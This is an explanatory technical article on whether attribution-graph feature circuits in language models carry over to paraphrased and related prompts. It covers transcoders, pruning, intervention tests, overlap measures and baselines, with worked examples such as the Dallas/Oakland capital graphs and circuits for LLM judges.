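# Whether feature circuits found on one prompt transfer to paraphrases and similar prompts

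## Feature circuits, attribution graphs and what transfer means

A feature circuit is a set of a language model's internal features, usually shown with the influences between them, that researchers offer as an explanation of how the model produced a particular answer. Most methods for finding circuits work on one prompt at a time, but users word the same question in many ways and ask similar questions about other things. A circuit "transfers" to the extent that the model handles these other prompts in the same way, which a trace of one prompt does not show by itself.

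The standard example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025). Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic, completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would probably answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised a similar sentence during training. Both would produce the same answer, so telling them apart requires examining the model's internal computation.

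### The parts a circuit can consist of

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Attention layers move information between positions, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process information within each position. Both add their output to the residual stream. The model uses the stream's final state to compute a score, called a logit, for every token it could produce next.

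Researchers have built circuits from parts of very different sizes. The largest are components, which are entire attention heads or MLP blocks. Each component does many unrelated jobs across different texts, which limits what one can learn from finding it in a circuit. Neurons, the individual units inside an MLP block, are much smaller, but many respond to several unrelated concepts, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons.

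Learned features are an attempt to avoid this problem. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that takes a vector of activations h from the model, computes z = f(W_enc·h + b_enc), and is trained to reconstruct h as W_dec·z + b_dec. z is much longer than h, often 32 times or more, but training keeps almost all of its entries at zero on any given input. Each entry is a feature. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active, and many features have a describable meaning, such as "Texas".

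A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input instead of reconstructing its own input. It therefore approximates the MLP's computation and can replace the MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This shortens attribution graphs, because one feature can replace a chain of near-duplicate features in successive layers.

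There is some dispute over whether learned features are worth the effort. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested circuits for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They measured faithfulness, the share of the full model's behaviour that remains when only the circuit responds to the input. Circuits of about 200 neurons came close to perfect faithfulness, matching circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. In *Circuit Tracing*, however, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found that transcoder features clearly beat neurons on measures of interpretability and graph quality. The two results are compatible, since the tests differ and the agreement benchmark consists of four simple sentence templates. One advantage of neurons for comparisons across prompts is that they are part of the model itself, whereas the set of learned features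 depends on how the dictionary was trained.

### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph is specific to one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens and the candidate outputs, and its edges represent each node's direct influence on later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues build it in four steps.

To build an attribution graph, researchers first replace the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. In a smaller 18-layer research model, replacing the MLPs with the best transcoder preserved the model's top next token on only half of a set of test prompts.

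The researchers next adapt the substitute to the prompt under study. At every layer and position, they add back the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's version of it, as an "error node" that nobody can interpret. They also freeze the attention patterns, meaning how much each position draws on each other position, and the denominators the model uses to normalise its activations. Both are held at the values they take on this prompt. The resulting "local replacement model" reproduces the original's activations and logits exactly by construction, but Ameisen and colleagues warn that an exact match does not guarantee the same mechanism.

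With attention and normalisation frozen, the input to each feature becomes a simple sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t),

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) adds up every linear route from the source's output to the target's input, through the residual stream and through the frozen attention heads. If a "Texas" feature has activation 4 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, the edge is 2. One backward pass through the model yields all the incoming edges of one target. These values are exact for direct effects, but, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, they leave out any influence a feature has on where the model attends.

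The last step is pruning, because even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The procedure takes the absolute value of each edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. Calling the resulting matrix A, it then adds up paths of every length:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

Each node gets an influence score from the entries of B that lead to the output logits, weighted by the probability of each output. The default setting keeps the highest-scoring nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence, which typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold.

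Researchers choose the pruning threshold, and Ameisen and colleagues call theirs arbitrary. On one acronym prompt, the default threshold left 55 nodes, while a threshold of 95% left 236. A feature can therefore appear in one pruned graph and be missing from another just because it fell slightly below the threshold in the second.

Researchers then examine the surviving features and group related ones by hand into supernodes with a shared label. In Lindsey and colleagues' diagram for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" features promote "Texas" features, "capital" features promote "say a capital" features, and both routes lead to "say Austin". The graph also has direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model uses a shortcut alongside its two-step reasoning.

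Others can repeat this on open models with *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), a software library that computes, prunes and displays these graphs for models of up to 14 billion parameters and lets users intervene on the features. Hanna and colleagues also found intermediate "Texas" features in their Dallas graph for Gemma-2 2B, a much weaker model than Haiku.

### Why the graph describes one prompt

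Error nodes, attention patterns and normalisation denominators change when the prompt changes. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point and becomes less accurate farther away. The graph also shows only the features that are active on the prompt, so it omits any feature that matters because it was suppressed.

Part of each edge is the same on every prompt. The route from one feature to another through the residual stream alone has a fixed "virtual weight", which is multiplied by the source feature's activation. Routes through attention heads also depend on the attention pattern. A paraphrase puts the words in different positions, which can change that pattern, so two features can both be active on the paraphrase and the edge between them can still have a different weight than on the original prompt.

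Ameisen and colleagues tried reading the fixed weights directly instead of starting from prompts, but they mostly found the global connections hard to understand. One problem was interference, in which features that are never active together can have large weights between them that have no effect in practice. The approach worked for two-digit addition, where they could restrict the analysis to features active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition problems.

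The researchers think circuit research should aim to find interpretable units whose connections are valid globally, and they say their own work "falls short by only offering a locally valid attribution graph". In a small experiment on how general the features themselves are, they wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. Features also seemed to become less general as the transcoder grew. This is feature splitting, in which a dictionary learns several narrow features where a person would expect one broad one. Grouping features into supernodes hides this problem on a single prompt, but it makes generalisation harder to study because different members of a group may be active on different prompts.

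In an August 2025 post by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe attribution graphs as "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not directly how it computes x + y. Hanna and colleagues also say that nobody yet knows how to combine circuits from several inputs into one coherent mechanism for a task.

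Attribution graphs also freeze attention, so they don't show why the model attended to a particular word. On a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph shows "Sally" features promoting the answer "Sally", but not why the model looked back at that word. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to explain attention scores through pairs of features. Many tools still leave this out, including the library for training cross-layer transcoders presented in *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026). Without this extension, two graphs can look alike even if the model attended to the key word for different reasons.

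### Interventions and overlap

An attribution graph is a hypothesis about the model, and researchers test it by changing activations in the original model and watching the output. Four terms recur in these tests, and the numbers used here to illustrate them are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Removing a unit's activation, or replacing it with a constant such as zero or its average over a dataset | A "Texas" feature has activation 5 on the prompt; zero ablation sets it to 0, and mean ablation sets it to its average, say 0.2 |
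| Patching | Replacing a unit's activation with its value from another prompt | A "California" feature has activation 0 on the Dallas prompt and 6 on an Oakland prompt; patching sets it to 6 on the Dallas prompt |
| Answer margin | The logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a named alternative | "Austin" has logit 14 and "Sacramento" 9, so the margin is 5; if an ablation lowers it to 2, the effect is 3 |
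| Jaccard overlap | The number of members two sets share, divided by the number found in either: \|A ∩ B\| / \|A ∪ B\| | Graphs with 40 and 50 features share 30, so the overlap is 30 / 60 = 0.5 |

Published interventions are often stronger than plain ablation or patching. To test the "Texas" step in Gemma-2 2B, Hanna and colleagues multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 and set the California features, which they had found on a prompt about Oakland, to 10 times their original value. The probability of "Austin" fell from 0.441 to 0.087, and "Sacramento" became the top prediction at 0.303. This is good evidence that the features can control which state's capital the model names, but weaker evidence about how much they contribute at their natural strength. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their own choice of strengths is "somewhat ad-hoc".

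Some tests of a graph are also almost certain to confirm it. With attention frozen, suppressing a feature must reduce the activation of the features it feeds directly, because the graph's edges and the intervention use the same weights. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's output as the most important check.

### Three things "the circuit transfers" can mean

Suppose someone has traced the Dallas prompt and then rewords it as "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". The statement that the circuit transfers could be any of three claims:

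1. The same features appear in the new prompt's graph. One tests this by tracing both prompts and comparing the two sets, for instance by Jaccard overlap.
2. The same features have the same effect when intervened on. Here one keeps the features chosen on the first prompt, ablates or patches them on the second, and measures the change in the answer margin.
3. The same account of the computation holds. For Dallas, the account predicts an intermediate "Texas" step on the new prompt too, and it predicts that replacing Texas with another state will change the answer to that state's capital.

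People often run these together, but each can be true without the others.

A feature can reappear on another prompt without having the same effect, so a list of shared features cannot replace an intervention. One of the Texas features in Haiku's graph is active on text about law and government in Texas. The legal part of its meaning is irrelevant to the question about Dallas but may be what matters on another prompt. A feature can even rank high by attribution and have no measurable effect. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied a task in which a model should detect that researchers have steered its activations towards some concept. The 200 transcoder features that most strongly promoted the answer "Yes" had no measurable causal effect on detection, while ablating fewer than 200 features from another group cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. That ranking used only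 direct effects on the output. Ameisen and colleagues found that influence summed over all paths predicts the results of ablation better, so the finding applies more to rankings by direct effect than to pruned graphs in general.

A feature's effect can also carry over to a prompt whose own attribution graph doesn't include that feature. California features play no part in the explanation of the Dallas prompt, but when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features on that prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

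The two-step account can still be right when the features change. Lindsey and colleagues traced the same question about Oakland and got an analogous graph, with "California" replacing "Texas" and "say Sacramento" replacing "say Austin". Some features have to differ between these two questions, or the model would give the wrong answer. Feature splitting can also make the features differ on a pure paraphrase. If the new wording activates a different set of Texas features, the two-step account is still right, but ablating the original set has no effect because those features are already at zero. Lindsey and colleagues therefore describe the generalisation they can detect from shared features and connections as "a lower bound".

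Finally, features and their effects can both transfer even when the explanation of the computation does not. If a prompt asks which city has the University of Texas's main campus, the "say Austin" features might well be active, and ablating them might well lower the logit of "Austin", but the question involves no step from a state to its capital. A paraphrase of the Dallas prompt could cause a subtler version of this problem if it made the model rely more on the direct route from Dallas to Austin and less on the route through Texas, since every feature could still be present. A model may also have several sets of components that can produce the same result, which makes it even riskier to infer the computation from a list of components.

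How much transfer matters depends on what someone wants to do with the circuit. Researchers who edit facts in a model already test for it routinely. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) uses the *CounterFact* dataset, which pairs each fact with paraphrases and with "neighbourhood" prompts about other subjects that share the original answer. A good edit changes the answer to the paraphrases without changing the answer to the neighbourhood prompts. An edit that worked only on its original wording would be close to useless, since users will phrase the question their own way.

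Explanations must meet the same demand, though fewer people check whether they do. An auditor who traces one refusal and concludes that the model refuses other dangerous requests for the same reason is relying on the third claim with evidence from only one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their case studies as "existence proofs" that a mechanism operates in certain contexts, and they suspect, but say they cannot guarantee, that similar mechanisms operate more widely.

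## Choosing the test prompts and the points of comparison

To test how widely a circuit applies, researchers need other prompts to try it on and a way to judge whether the resulting overlap is high or low. An overlap of 50% can be close to the most one could expect, or no higher than the overlap between circuits for two different tasks.

### Kinds of change to test

The table lists six kinds of change, roughly from smallest to largest.

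| Change | Original prompt | Test prompt |
|---|---|---|
| New content in the same template | The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17 | The plan lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17 |
| Reworded instruction | On a scale of 1 to 5, how grammatically acceptable is this sentence? | Rate the grammatical acceptability of this sentence on a scale from 1 to 5. |
| Renamed labels or reordered parts | Sentence: "…" | Input: "…" |
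| Same relation, another entity | The capital of the state containing Dallas is | The capital of the state containing Oakland is |
| Another relation | The capital of the state containing Dallas is | The governor of the state containing Dallas is |
| Another language or surrounding text | The capital of the state containing Dallas is | The same question in French, or after a paragraph about football |

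The easiest test keeps the template and changes the content. For example, the model has to name a year later than 1741 whether the sentence is about a war or a plan, so everything in the circuit except the features for the noun should carry over. If it doesn't, the tracing method is probably unstable or the circuit was specific to one example, and harder tests would be difficult to interpret. Passing this test shows only that the circuit works within the template.

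A paraphrased prompt has the same meaning as the original, so an explanation of how the model answers one should also hold for the other. If the features change, the model may be using a different method, or the same concept may just be split across several narrower features (feature splitting). Intervening on the new features can help to tell which. It also helps to hold out some phrasings for testing. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) did this in one experiment, inserting activations from prompts in three phrasings into prompts with a held-out phrasing. Across the paper's tests with varied phrasings, the interventions mostly still worked, but less often than when the phrasing stayed the same.

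Renaming a label or moving part of the prompt doesn't change the question, but it changes the cues that the model may use to locate the relevant text. A circuit can therefore fail on the edited prompt because the model locates the text differently, even if it evaluates the text in the same way. If the circuit passes, it doesn't depend on those particular labels or that order.

When a test prompt names another entity, the features for the state and the answer should change while the "capital" features stay, as happens when Oakland replaces Dallas. A perfect match between the two graphs would therefore be a bad sign. If the new graph has no features for an intermediate state, the model may have memorised that answer, and the two-step account may apply only to Dallas.

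When the prompt asks for the governor instead of the capital, the Texas features should remain and the "capital" features should disappear. If the Texas features remain and have a similar effect, the model probably has a representation of the state that it can reuse for different questions. If the "capital" features remain too, their label is probably too narrow. *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses* (2026) measures how much of the change in the answer caused by replacing an entity carries over to other questions, and how much is specific to one relation.

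The choice of which layers to compare also matters. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, gave six models the same texts or images with different questions. Changing the question barely affected the models' hidden states in early layers, but the effect grew with depth. Shared early-layer features are therefore weak evidence that a model handles two questions alike.

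Translating the prompt or adding a long passage before the question changes much of the model's input. Features that appear in several languages and have the same effect in each probably represent meanings rather than particular words. If the circuit doesn't transfer to these prompts, it may still explain how the model recalls capitals in short English prompts, but not how it recalls them in general.

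This ordering reflects how different the prompts look to a reader, which may not match how differently the model processes them. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the differences within GPT-2 small using gradients, which describe how the model's error on a prompt would respond to small changes in its weights. In a simple agreement task, the gradients for two rewordings of a prompt differed only 13% as much as those for prompts with different content. In a task about the colours of objects, the figure was 81%. The researchers averaged over rewordings before comparing contents, which probably inflates these ratios somewhat, but a paraphrase is still a much bigger change for the model in some tasks than in others.

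### Which prompts are eligible

A test prompt is eligible only if the model shows the behaviour under study, which usually means that it answers correctly. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) use indirect-object prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary", and keep only those that the model answers correctly. To study gender bias, they keep only prompts that the model gets wrong because of the bias, since the wrong answer is what they want to explain.

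A circuit can seem not to transfer to a prompt when the model doesn't know the answer. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) suppressed Gemma-2 2B's features for one US state and amplified those for another, to make the model name the second state's capital. This worked for 72.8% of 2,450 state pairs when they used the best combination of features for each pair, but it rarely worked when the second state was Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont or Alaska. The model gives those states' capitals a low probability even without an intervention, so these failures probably reflect gaps in its knowledge rather than a difference between circuits.

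Excluding the prompts that confuse a model removes the wordings on which its mechanism is most likely to differ. If a model answers 12 of 20 rewordings correctly and the other 8 are excluded, any claim of transfer covers only those 12, and readers need to know about the exclusions.

Researchers should also record the answer margin on every prompt. Suppose the margin is 5 on the original prompt and 0.5 on a paraphrase, and ablating a feature lowers both by 1. The ablation changes the answer only on the paraphrase, so the feature looks more important there, even though its effect on the margin is the same.

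Small margins also make faithfulness unreliable. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, compute it as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)),

where m is the answer margin, C is the circuit, G is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component set to its value from a contrasting prompt. When the denominator is close to zero, tiny changes in the numerator can produce almost any score. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, who use a similar ratio, skip pairs of prompts whose results differ by less than 0.05 and report the median of the rest.

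Token positions are harder to control, since almost any paraphrase moves some words. Many automatic methods for finding circuits of components avoid the problem by adding up each edge's scores over all positions. Haklay and colleagues found that this creates two kinds of error. An edge that scores +10 at one token and −10 at another adds up to zero and drops out of the circuit. An edge with small scores at many tokens can also outrank one with a large score at the only token that matters. In their test on indirect-object prompts in GPT-2 small, letting scores cancel across positions replaced 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, whereas changing the sample of prompts replaced 3.9%.

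Their alternative, position-aware edge attribution patching, scores every edge separately at each position. It estimates the effect of replacing the edge's value z with its value z* from a contrasting prompt as

(z* − z) · ∇M,

where ∇M is the gradient of the answer margin (or a similar measure) with respect to the input of the receiving component. For attention heads, which carry information between positions, the method replaces one query, key or value at a time, recomputes the head's output and applies the same formula to the change. On the task of naming a later year, the resulting circuits matched the faithfulness of position-blind ones with orders of magnitude fewer edges.

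To combine prompts of different lengths, Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans. "War" and "Black Plague" can both be the "Subject" span, even though they have different numbers of tokens. The researchers add up an edge's scores within each span and then average over prompts. This works only if the spans come in the same order in every prompt, so "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" would need separate circuits. One could compare those circuits only by ignoring positions.

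It is better to discard token positions after selecting the edges than before. Feldhus and colleagues rank edges at their positions, then merge those that connect the same two components. They also count positions from the end of the prompt so that the final "Rating:" label lines up across prompts.

Some circuits still work well when positions shift. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports results for a subject-verb agreement circuit on six variations of a sentence template. The circuit was between 81% and 88% sufficient to control the verb on most variations, compared with 83% on the original template. The exception was the variation with an adverb just before the verb.

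### Rewording the contrasting prompt

An attribution graph needs only one prompt, but patching needs a second one to supply the replacement values. In methods such as edge attribution patching, the second prompt is usually a "corrupted" prompt with a different answer. These methods treat every difference in activations between the two prompts as potentially relevant to the answer, so if one prompt is reworded, the other has to be reworded in the same way.

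One of Zhang and colleagues' tasks contrasts "After the long meeting, Ronald said that" with the same sentence about Amy, to find out how the model chooses between "he" and "she". If a researcher changes "After" to "Following" only in Ronald's sentence, the comparison mixes the effect of the name with the effect of the new word. The circuit found might then differ from the original even if the model chooses the pronoun in exactly the same way. The paraphrased pair should also keep the same swap of Ronald for Amy, because the choice of contrast affects which circuit a method finds.

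Zhang and colleagues reject any reworded pair that breaks one of five rules:

- The reworded prompt ends in the same token as the original.
- The key name, number or noun appears as many times as before.
- The two reworded prompts differ only where the original two did, and by the same substitution.
- The new wording doesn't hint at the answer, for instance by mentioning a country in a question about citizenship.
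- The new wording doesn't introduce a new source, such as a journalist or narrator.

The researchers had Claude draft the templates, checked them by hand and filled them in with a script. They decided against letting a model paraphrase each prompt freely, because it might drop a modifier or add a pronoun in only one prompt of a pair.

These rules are a good starting point, but they don't guarantee that a paraphrase changes only the wording. Some of the agreement paraphrases put "The novel records that" in front of an unchanged sentence, and this added text seems to conflict with the last rule. Another changes "students who loved" to "students fond of", which loses the past tense. A failure on such a prompt would be hard to attribute to wording alone.

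### Three reference points for an overlap figure

Two samples of prompts rarely yield the same circuit, even when the wording is identical. Researchers can measure this difference with a split-half ceiling. They divide the original prompts into two random halves, find a circuit on each half and compute the overlap, then repeat this for several random splits. If the circuits from the two halves overlap by 65%, and the circuit for a paraphrase overlaps with the original circuit by 60%, then paraphrasing has changed the circuit little.

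The prompts used for the ceiling should share one wording. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes agreement circuits in GPT-2 small that fall into two groups by template, with almost no overlap between the groups. If a dataset mixed these templates, random halves of it would each contain both kinds, so the circuits found on the two halves might match closely and hide the difference between templates.

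The best available baseline for the overlap between attribution graphs comes from tracing several prompts that use the same template with different content. A single graph can't be split in half, and tracing the same prompt twice should give the same graph. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses a similar baseline for circuits of components, the overlap between circuits from fresh draws of the same kind of input. For attention, this overlap was only 0.014 to 0.042 higher than the overlap between different kinds of input, so most of the disagreement between kinds would have appeared even if the kind of input had stayed the same.

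The random null is the overlap that chance alone would produce. If a method selects k parts out of n, two random selections share k²/n of them on average, which gives a Jaccard overlap of about

k / (2n − k).

Two random sets of 200 edges drawn from the same 10,000 have an expected overlap (intersection over union) of about 1%. If they are drawn from 1,000, it is 11%, so the null depends heavily on how many parts the method could have selected. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) applies a null of this kind to circuits for 200 individual facts in GPT-2 Large. Across all 19,900 pairs, the circuits overlapped substantially more than random sets of the same sizes. This rules out chance but little else, since almost any two English prompts require some of the same processing.

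Overlap with circuits for other tasks shows how much of an overlap score comes from general processing. If an unrelated question scores as high as a paraphrase, it would be misleading to count the paraphrase's score as transfer. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) compares attribution graphs for truthfulness and reasoning and reports that they shared only a small minority of their features. The shared features in early layers were probably related to syntax or other general properties of text. The most informative comparison task has the same length and answer format as the original, so that mainly the question differs.

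Raw overlap can be a poor guide to whether a circuit transfers. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks that differed in complexity, syntax or domain, found a circuit of components for each variant, and tested whether it remained faithful on the others. To allow for noise, they counted a failure only when the loss of faithfulness exceeded the variation from resampling the test prompts. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. The median edge overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither. Chance would give about 0.03, so both groups would easily pass a test against a random baseline. Because most pairs transferred in only one direction, researchers should test each circuit on the other's prompts.

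### A worked example: circuits for rating text

Feldhus and colleagues published one of the few paraphrase tests that include all three reference points. They studied language models that judge text by rating it from 1 to 5. Their circuits consist of attention heads, MLP blocks and the edges between them, so the results don't directly show whether feature circuits would transfer.

They reworded the prompts for three tasks: rating how grammatical a sentence is (CoLA), how similar two sentences are (STS-B), and how well a hypothesis follows from a premise (MNLI). The lighter rewording changed only the instruction. The heavier one also renamed the labels, so that "Premise" and "Hypothesis" became "Statement A" and "Statement B", and rephrased the question. For the ceiling, they randomly split each task's 145 to 189 prompt pairs in half ten times.

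The table gives the percentage of edges that each new circuit shares with the original, for circuits of the 50, 100 and 200 highest-ranked edges.

| Model and task | Instruction reworded (50 / 100 / 200) | Labels also renamed (50 / 100 / 200) | Split-half ceiling (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, CoLA | 62.7 / 67.6 / 73.0 | 38.8 / 50.0 / 55.7 | 75.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, STS-B | 62.1 / 59.6 / 66.5 | 17.7 / 31.6 / 42.4 | 75.2 |
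| Qwen2.5-7B, MNLI | 67.3 / 74.0 / 74.9 | 40.0 / 48.2 / 52.4 | 61.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B, CoLA | 49.2 / 56.2 / 55.0 | 31.0 / 34.1 / 42.4 | 34.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B, STS-B | 42.2 / 59.4 / 54.3 | 42.9 / 45.6 / 49.7 | 77.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B, MNLI | 54.2 / 53.6 / 53.5 | 39.4 / 43.1 / 44.4 | 64.8 |

The random null is 0.7% to 5%, and circuits for different judging tasks overlap by 24% to 49%.

Feldhus and colleagues conclude that rewording the instruction changes a circuit about as much as resampling the data does. They cite Qwen's MNLI circuit, which kept 74.9% of its top 200 edges, compared with a resampling ceiling of 65% to 70%. Their conclusion holds on average. For the top 100 edges, the six reworded circuits have a mean overlap of 61.7%, and the mean ceiling is 64.9%. But individual circuits vary widely. Both STS-B circuits and Gemma's MNLI circuit fall 11 to 18 points below their ceilings, while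 Qwen's MNLI circuit and Gemma's CoLA circuit exceed theirs by 12 and 21 points.

An overlap can exceed its "ceiling" because the two figures come from different comparisons. The split-half circuits come from separate sets of examples, each half the size of the sample. The paraphrase test seems to have used the same examples in both wordings, so quirks of particular examples affect both circuits alike. If the wording stayed the same, this test would give an overlap of 100%. Sample size also matters a lot. For Gemma's ratings of Yelp reviews, the split-half overlap rose from 22.4% with 145 pairs of prompts to 46.5% with 500. A fairer test would compare the original wording on one half of the examples with the new wording on the other half, and use the ordinary split-half overlap as its ceiling.

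Renaming the labels had a larger effect. Feldhus and colleagues put the further loss at 10 to 25 points. That is typical of the table, but the extremes are no loss for Gemma's STS-B circuit at the top 50 and 44 points for Qwen's. At the top 100, five of the six circuits end up with overlaps in the 24% to 49% range found between different tasks. Changing the labels therefore seems to have altered the selected edges about as much as changing the task did. This may be partly because the original prompts for all three tasks contain "On a scale of 1 to 5" and end in "Rating:", which would raise the overlap between tasks. The heavier rewording also changed the question, so isolating the effect of the labels would require a version that changes only the labels.

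The overlap in components was higher, at 51% to 86% after the lighter rewording and 38.5% to 65.5% after the heavier one. Feldhus and colleagues take this to mean that the model uses the same components even where the edges shift. However, circuits for different tasks also overlap more in components than in edges. In Gemma's top-200 circuits, those found before and after the heavier rewording shared about 58% of their components on each task, while the circuits for MNLI shared 61% with those for CoLA and 62% with those for STS-B.

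## Measuring how far two graphs overlap

The overlap between two attribution graphs depends on what a researcher counts, how much weight each item gets and what qualifies as a match. The same pair of graphs can score 0.45 or 0.56 depending on just one of these choices, so an overlap score means little unless the researcher states all three.

### A worked example: Dallas and Oakland

Birardi and Paulo published enough detail about one pair of graphs to show how the choices affect the measured overlap. They traced "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" in Gemma-2 2B, then the same question about Oakland. They compared 203 features from the Dallas graph with 210 from the Oakland graph.

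They also labelled the features using fixed rules based on the words each feature responds to in a few short probe prompts. A feature that is consistently most active on "Texas" gets the label "Texas". A later-layer feature that is most active just before "Austin" gets the label "Say (Austin)".

| Group | Features | Share of influence, Dallas graph | Share of influence, Oakland graph |
|---|---|---|---|
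| In both graphs, same label | 119 | 50.6% | 49.2% |
| In both graphs, different label | 29 | 12.3% | 13.7% |
| In one graph only | 55 (Dallas), 62 (Oakland) | 21.7% | 19.5% |

The graphs share 148 features and contain 265 distinct features in total, so the Jaccard overlap is 148 / 265 = 0.56. If a shared feature counts only when it has the same label in both graphs, the overlap falls to 119 / 265 = 0.45.

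Jaccard scores sound lower than the percentages most people would use to describe the same overlap. The 148 shared features make up 73% of the Dallas features and 70% of the Oakland ones. When two graphs of equal size have a Jaccard score of J, each shares 2J / (1 + J) of its features with the other. With a score of 0.5, for example, two thirds of each graph's features also appear in the other.

Most of the 29 label changes match the change in the question. Fifteen features go from "Say (Austin)" to "Say (Sacramento)", four go from "Texas" to "California", and six make similar changes. Only four get unrelated labels. But a feature labeled "Say (Austin)" in one graph and "Say (Sacramento)" in the other is probably a general feature for naming a capital, which would make both labels too narrow. If so, the model's choice of Austin over Sacramento must come mostly from the 117 features that appear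 in only one graph, or from differences in how strongly the shared features are active.

A researcher could also match features by role, so that any feature promoting the correct capital counts as "say the capital" in both graphs. By this measure, the Dallas and Oakland graphs would probably overlap almost completely. Feature splitting does not affect role matching, which suits the claim that the same account of the computation holds for both prompts, but the narrower claim that the same features appear calls for matching exact features. Someone who expects the two accounts to agree can choose role labels that make them agree, so it is safer to fix the labelling rules before looking at the second graph.

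Fixed rules can also produce errors. When Birardi and Paulo compared questions about books, 39.7% of the shared features received unrelated labels in the two graphs. They think this is largely because their keyword matching handles literary names such as "Anna Karenina" badly.

### Weighting features by influence

Plain Jaccard overlap gives a feature that barely affects the answer the same weight as one that dominates the graph. A weighted version is

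J_w = Σ min(aᵢ, bᵢ) / Σ max(aᵢ, bᵢ),

where aᵢ and bᵢ are feature i's shares of the total influence in the two graphs, and a feature that is missing from a graph has a share of zero there.

Weighting features by their influence can change the result a lot. Suppose two graphs of 100 features share only 10, but those 10 carry 80% of the influence in both graphs, in the same proportions. The plain overlap is 10 / 190 = 0.05, and the weighted overlap is 0.8 / 1.2 = 0.67. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) counted all edges equally in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, and they say a weighted measure might reveal a stable core in their results, surrounded by edges that vary.

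Weighting makes little difference for Dallas and Oakland, because the shared features are about as influential, on average, as the others. The published totals give an upper limit on the weighted overlap, though not its exact value. The shared features can contribute at most 49.2 + 12.3 = 61.5 percentage points to the numerator. The three groups add up to 84.6% of the influence in the Dallas graph and 82.4% in the Oakland graph, so the denominator is at least 84.6 + 82.4 − 61.5 = 105.5. The weighted overlap of these features is therefore no more than 0.58, compared with 0.56 without weights.

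In some of Birardi and Paulo's other comparisons, two graphs overlap more when measured by shared features than by the influence those features carry. Graphs for two books share 48.9% of their features, slightly more than the 44.8% for two paintings. But features with the same label in both graphs carry only 25% of the influence for books, compared with 36% for paintings.

Influence is also an imperfect measure of importance because it is an estimate from the graph. In Birardi and Paulo's interventions, the features with the most influence were often not the ones that could change the answer. A weighted overlap therefore shows whether the same features have high influence in both graphs, but not whether those features can change the answer.

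### Features, positions or edges

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) defines a feature node by its layer and token position, as other work on attribution graphs does, so one feature active on three tokens is three nodes. Paraphrasing moves words, so if a match requires the same position, a "Dallas" feature active on that word in both wordings counts as a difference.

For reworded prompts, it is usually better to count each feature once, regardless of where it is active. This requires a rule for combining the feature's influence across positions. Birardi and Paulo rank features by their highest influence at any position, but adding the values up would be just as reasonable. Merging positions loses information, however. A "capital" feature might be active on the word "capital" in one prompt and on the last word, where the model produces its answer, in another. These could be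 different steps in the computation, but a merged count treats them as the same.

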